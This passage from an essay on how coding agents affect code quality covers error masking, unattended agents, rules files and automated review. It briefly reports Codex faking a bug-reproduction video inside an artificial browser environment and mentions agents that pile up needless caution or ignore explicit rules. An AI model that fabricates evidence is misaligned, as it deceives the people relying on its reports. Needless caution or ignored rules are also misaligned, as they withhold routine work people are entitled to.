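- Code that masks errors rose by 47 percent. This includes code that catches exceptions and code that silently skips a missing value.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74 percent.

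Critics of agents would predict these trends, and the third is one of the few measurements of excess error handling outside a laboratory. But GitClear counts every construct that can hide an error, including those a careful engineer would want. Harding himself says that maintainers have to work out which handlers someone added for a good reason.

A trend over time does not show what caused it. AI use grew between 2023 and 2026, but companies also changed their staff, their budgets and the kinds of software they wrote. Refactoring was already declining before Claude Code came out.

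The fall in refactoring is also too large for AI-assisted commits alone to explain. According to LeadDev, they make up a quarter of all commits. If they were of normal size and the other commits had stayed the same, refactoring would have fallen by only 25 percent even if no AI-assisted commit moved any code. For a fall of 70 percent, AI-assisted commits would have to be much larger than others, GitClear would have to be missing a lot of AI use, or people would have to be refactoring less in their own work too. AI-assisted commits could more easily explain the rise in error masking. They would need to contain nearly three times as much of it as commits did in 2023.

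SlopCodeBench found that verbosity barely rose in human projects, with a median increase of 0.002 across the 321 projects that had enough commits from both before and after January 2024. This finding and GitClear's can both be true, because GitClear measures new changes and SlopCodeBench measures the whole codebase, where old code dilutes the new. Open-source projects may also review changes more strictly than companies do.

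GitClear has a commercial reason to publicise such problems, since it offers in another report to run the same kind of analysis for readers' own teams. But it has also published favourable findings about AI. In January 2026 it found that heavy AI users produced at least four times as much lasting code as people who did not use AI, though it warned that this partly reflected who was using AI most. Harding also told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

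### HumanLayer's unattended agents

Some companies have let agents extend a product for months with almost no supervision. In his talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) said that HumanLayer went "full lights off" in July 2025, meaning that nobody read the code. Eventually a fault appeared that the agents could not fix, however carefully his team prompted them. Someone had to look for it in code that nobody had read for three months, while the site was down and users were angry.

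The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the experiment lasted three or four months and produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code. The code had four separate processes that exchanged messages in several ways. Horthy called the part that tracks which step the program has reached an "insanely complicated state machine". HumanLayer abandoned the whole codebase.

The team had deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it. The case is therefore a useful test of whether agents rethink a design without a person prompting them, and here they did not. It is a poor guide to the results a team would get by correcting bad code early. The models also dated from mid-2025, and HumanLayer did not publish the code or build the same product with closer supervision for comparison.

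Horthy's company sells a tool that helps engineers direct agents and review their plans, so he benefits if unattended agents fail. But he once recommended reading agents' plans and not their code, as he recalls in Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, and he changed his mind. He now believes models have hardly improved at keeping a codebase in good condition, though he told his audience, "I cannot prove this".

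An OpenAI team had a better experience with agents that people directed. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that the team built over five months without writing any code by hand, and that employees use every day. Lopopolo thinks it would otherwise have taken about ten times as long. The team gave its agents more direction than HumanLayer did, but it also used later models than HumanLayer had at the start, so it is unclear from the two accounts whether the direction or the models made the difference.

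## How far instructions and review remove these habits

The contrast between OpenAI's team and HumanLayer fits the argument that agents write good code when people instruct them properly, and some experiments also support it. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the excess in their repairs by about a third, and the erosion in GPT-5.5's programs fell by more than half when the model received a list of habits to avoid. But agents in the ETH Zurich experiment still copied vulnerabilities after being warned about bugs in existing code.

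### Telling an agent what to leave out

Anthropic publishes prompting guides for its models, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* deals with work that nobody asked for. When a developer requests an open-ended feature, this model sometimes also fixes nearby code, extends behaviour the request did not mention, or saves more test files than the change needs. Anthropic suggests an instruction with these rules:

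- If the agent finds an old bug, it should report it at the end, and fix it only if the new feature can't work otherwise.
- If the request is ambiguous, it should follow the reading that the wording and the surrounding code best support, state that assumption, and not build for the other readings as well.
- It should save tests only if the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for this kind of change, with roughly one test for each behaviour.

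Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that unrequested additions and saved test code "drop substantially" with this instruction and that the model completes as many tasks as before.

In the charity discount run, an agent with this instruction would write one test and leave the export script alone. It might still add the fallback for customers without a "charity" field, because an older test fails without the fallback and the agent could conclude that the feature needs it.

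The instruction also discourages redesign, so an agent that follows it will mention that the discount chain is getting long but still add a fourth if-statement. Using the surrounding code to settle ambiguities could also spread bad patterns, because agents in the ETH experiment copied more when the researchers asked them to match the existing style.

*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's advice for the next model, released in November 2026, treats some of this behaviour as a fault. It lists problems that users may see, including a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it, or that reports nearby problems without fixing them. The instruction for Fable 5.1 asks for that kind of reporting. Anthropic does not blame old instructions for the fault, but it tells users to review any they carry over from Fable 5.1.

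Its remedy is to tell the agent who owns the code, and the right behaviour does depend on that. Suppose an agent finds three near-copies of a function while working on something else. If it is preparing a change to a stranger's open-source library, it should probably mention the copies and leave them alone, because the maintainers may have reasons for them and would have to review the extra change. If it works for the print shop's two developers, it should probably merge the copies. The code looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to guess unless somebody tells it who the owner is.

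The Fable 5.2 guide also has a section on keeping "caution from piling up", which concerns agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. That is a different problem from adding error handling, but defensive code could build up in a similar way. If an agent saved the note "always check for a missing field" after one failure, every later session would read it, including sessions working on code where the field is always present. Anthropic's suggested changes include deleting lines from the notes and rules that agents carry, and a team could look for notes like this one at the same time.

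Instructions barely change some habits. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still deliberated before answering when told not to, except at the lowest effort setting.

### Why rules files stop working

Teams usually put lasting instructions in a rules file, called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for most other agents. Claude Code reads the file at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, it should give Claude lasting context it "can't infer from code alone", such as the purpose of the export script.

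But agents may not follow the file. In a post about the agent Cline running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer at Columbia's DAPLab complains that it ignored explicit rules and its memory files. It added comments to a codebase that had none, and when something failed, it might wrap everything in try-catch without fixing the cause. As the rules grew, they began to contradict each other.

The DAPLab developer now has the agent find the rules that apply to each request, check them for conflicts and put the result at the top of the prompt. For longer jobs, the agent writes a plan in a separate file and must test and tick off each step before starting the next. The developer calls this enforcement, but the agent still does the checking, so it could skip the checks too. The developer says these methods work but gives no measurements, and the model used dates from 2025.

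Many rules files contain common mistakes. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues collected common mistakes in such files from 14 articles, then checked automatically for them in the files of 100 popular open-source projects. They found that 62 percent of the files contained rules that a linter (a program that checks code for style and simple faults) could apply instead. Forty-two percent had more than 200 lines, and Anthropic warns that Claude follows instructions less well above that length. Thirty-five percent contained specialised instructions that most tasks don't need. Many files had more than one of these faults. The researchers did not test whether the faults make agents write worse code.

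Anthropic recommends updating the file whenever Claude repeats a mistake or a review turns up something Claude should have known, which makes the file's length hard to control. A team that adds two three-line rules a week will pass 200 lines in about eight months. The team therefore also has to delete rules, starting with contradictory ones, because Anthropic warns that Claude may choose between them arbitrarily.

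Newer models may need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's built-in instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that the models didn't need the deleted text to complete tasks. But if the evaluations score only whether code works, they would not show whether the models began to add more needless checks.

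A linter applies a rule every time, so it is a better place for any rule that a program can check. The print shop could set one to reject every handler that catches all exceptions. Some engineers write the linter's error message as an instruction that explains the rule, so that the agent fixes the cause instead of looking for a way around the check. But a linter can't distinguish a function that returns 0 for a customer's debt from a loop that sensibly skips an unreadable file on a failing disk, so it will reject both or accept both.

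### Good code as an example

Agents copy the code they find, so a team can make sure they find better code. Some engineers bring one example of each repeated pattern up to a high standard, then ask the agent for another like it. They mark the versions it should not copy with a comment such as "AVOID". Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team also recommends using source code as a reference, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5*.

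The ETH experiment supports the idea, at least for security, because all three models wrote better web programs when the neighbouring code was secure than when there was none.

For the print shop, the best example would be a finished table of discount rules, with one row per rule. An agent asked to add a student discount would probably add a row. But the shop has to spend six hours on the redesign before it has that table.

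A good example can also suit only some kinds of code. The function that records payments needs careful error handling, but an agent that copies it when writing the export script will add just as much there. The shop would need one example of code that must not fail, another of a plain script that stops when something goes wrong, and a note about when to use each.

Removing bad code is more reliable than marking it, because deleted code can't mislead anyone. Telling older assistants to ignore defective code that a developer had disabled reduced the resulting defects by at most about a fifth. "AVOID" comments might work better because they can name the version to use instead.

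### A second agent that looks for needless code

Agents often recognise a flaw when someone asks about it. Once the code works, a team can ask an agent in a new session to review the change for checks against conditions that can't occur, or for logic that repeats an existing function. A new session helps because its context doesn't contain the decisions that led to the extra code.

Dan Luu, a programmer who uses agents heavily for testing, reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that false bug reports fell substantially when independent agents repeatedly checked whether an alleged bug occurred. Giving the reviewing agents different personas worked better for the same money than repeating the same question, and adding "contrarian" personas improved the results again. These are his impressions from using different set-ups on different projects.

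Luu also describes how an agent can mislead a reviewer. In 2025 he asked Codex which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. When he tested this by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. He now asks agents to examine the code that produces such a video separately from the video.

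A reviewer that deletes checks can do more harm than one that reports false bugs. Suppose a change to the payment function contains ten checks, each costing $20 a month in upkeep. Three are needless, and the other seven each save $500 a month. The reviewing agent removes 70 percent of the needless checks but also 10 percent of the useful ones. On average, it removes 2.1 needless checks, which saves $42 a month, and 0.7 useful ones, which loses a net $336 a month. In the export script, where none of the checks is worth its upkeep, the same reviewer can only help.

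The figures are invented, but they suggest that a team should let an agent remove checks freely from throwaway scripts but only propose removing them from important code. The agent could support each proposal by removing the check and running the tests, as Goel and colleagues did. That would catch some mistakes, but not the removal of a check that protects against a failure no test covers.

Luu has not managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving software without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or user reports. He writes that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

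### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, and its developers have moved most of the reading to agents. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explain what happens to a typical change:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh context.
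2. On the pull request, several agents hunt for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and the system ranks those that survive by severity. A separate review covers security. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person.
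4. The tests run again on the latest version of the codebase. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. It measures how much human time each pull request takes and tracks incidents and reverts (changes it has to undo) to make sure that reading less code doesn't lead to more repairs.

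From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, total reverts would have risen by only 20 percent. The process may not explain all of the improvement, because the team could also have been using better models by September.

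Reverts are weak evidence about either of the critics' complaints, because a team reverts a change when it breaks something, and a needless fallback or a fourth copy of a function usually breaks nothing. The same figures could improve while both problems became more common. Osmani, Lunt and Wang accept that review is meant to give colleagues a shared understanding of the codebase as well as to catch faults, and the team's measurements don't cover that either.

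Luu offers a stronger defence of merging code that no person has read. He spent ten years at Centaur, a chip company that did not review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. For some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, it had about 1,000 machines running tests around the clock, mostly on randomly generated inputs. He has since used this method successfully on many kinds of software. Random tests are good at exposing a fallback that returns the wrong answer, but they can't show whether the next developer will understand the code.

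### Can automated review add needless checks?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review in a single night, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code.

A long run like this can happen if the process ends only when a reviewer finds nothing to object to. If a reviewer raises some point in 90 percent of rounds, however good the code is, the process will take ten rounds on average. At 98 percent, it will take fifty. In the 50-round case, if the agent that wrote the code answers half of the points with a new check, the change will gain about 25 checks overnight. There is no evidence that this happened to the team, but it would be the automated version of Ronacher's fear that every pass through a loop adds a small defence.

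Voting on findings doesn't keep unnecessary checks out of the code, because a finding can be true and still not matter. For example, every verifier should confirm that an export script stops with an error if an invoice has no date, but that error costs only about $10 of a developer's time. Ranking findings by severity helps only if the ranking reflects what a failure would cost this particular shop, and the reviewing agent knows no more about that than the agent that wrote the script. A reviewer looking for bugs is also far more likely to report a missing check than an unnecessary one. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a project in which repeated requests to make code more secure led to overengineered code.

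Teams could reduce the risk by requiring each finding to name the harm and who would suffer it, and by letting the author close a finding as "not worth fixing". They could also limit the reviewer to the changed lines, so it couldn't hold up a charity discount over flaws in the export script. But then the reviewer would never point out that the discount rules need a redesign. Letting the reviewer comment on old code without blocking the merge might be better.

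Researchers could measure the effect of review by comparing each change before its first review with the version the team merged. They would count the checks added during review, cause failures on purpose, and see how many of those checks prevented harm. If most did, critics would have little reason to worry about automated review.

### What a person still has to supply

Many of these questions depend on facts that are not in the codebase. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by a member of the Claude Code team, calls the gaps between what the user has told Claude and the real situation "unknowns". When Claude meets one, it acts on its best guess of what the user wants. The post describes Fable as the first Claude model whose work is limited mainly by how well the user can clear up these unknowns.

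An agent can help find them. The Decoder describes how Shihipar has Claude interview him one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall structure. Before adding the charity discount, an agent might ask how many more discounts the shop expects, a question it can come up with from the code but only the owner can answer.

The print shop could supply the most important facts in a few lines:

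```
Payments: a payment we fail to record can cost us $50,000. If anything
looks wrong, stop with an error. Never fill in a missing value.
```

One of us runs the export script by hand once a month and can rerun it, so it needs no error handling. You may rewrite it completely.

Customer records: every record has a "charity" field. If a test record
lacks it, correct the test.

We expect about six more discounts after this one. We wrote the chain of if-statements for three rules. Before you extend it, propose a redesign and wait for our answer. Every existing total must stay the same, including totals for orders that get two discounts.

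You own this code. If you find duplicates in files you are changing,
merge them.
```

Most of these lines give a reason or a fact, so an agent can apply them to cases that the developers didn't think of. The line about customer records removes the only apparent reason for the fallback. The line about six more discounts shows that a redesign is worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions, redesigning and adding all seven discounts would take 13 hours, while patching would take 28. Asking for a proposal first lets the developers check that the redesign won't change what a customer with two discounts pays.

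The shop should put the facts about payments and the export script in its rules file, because they apply to many tasks. The facts about the charity field and the discounts belong in the request, since the ParanoiaEval results suggest that agents may overlook facts in a project's files.

This instruction could still fail. An agent may ignore a line, or merge two functions that look alike but differ for a good reason. The facts can also go out of date. If the shop later runs the export script every night and sends the results straight to the tax office, "add no error handling" will be bad advice, and the agent will probably follow it until somebody changes the file.

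Agents can check some of the facts themselves. Before relying on the "charity" field, an agent with database access could count the customer records that lack it. Even one would show that the developers were wrong. The agent can't look up how many discounts the owner will want next year, or how much a lost payment would hurt the shop.
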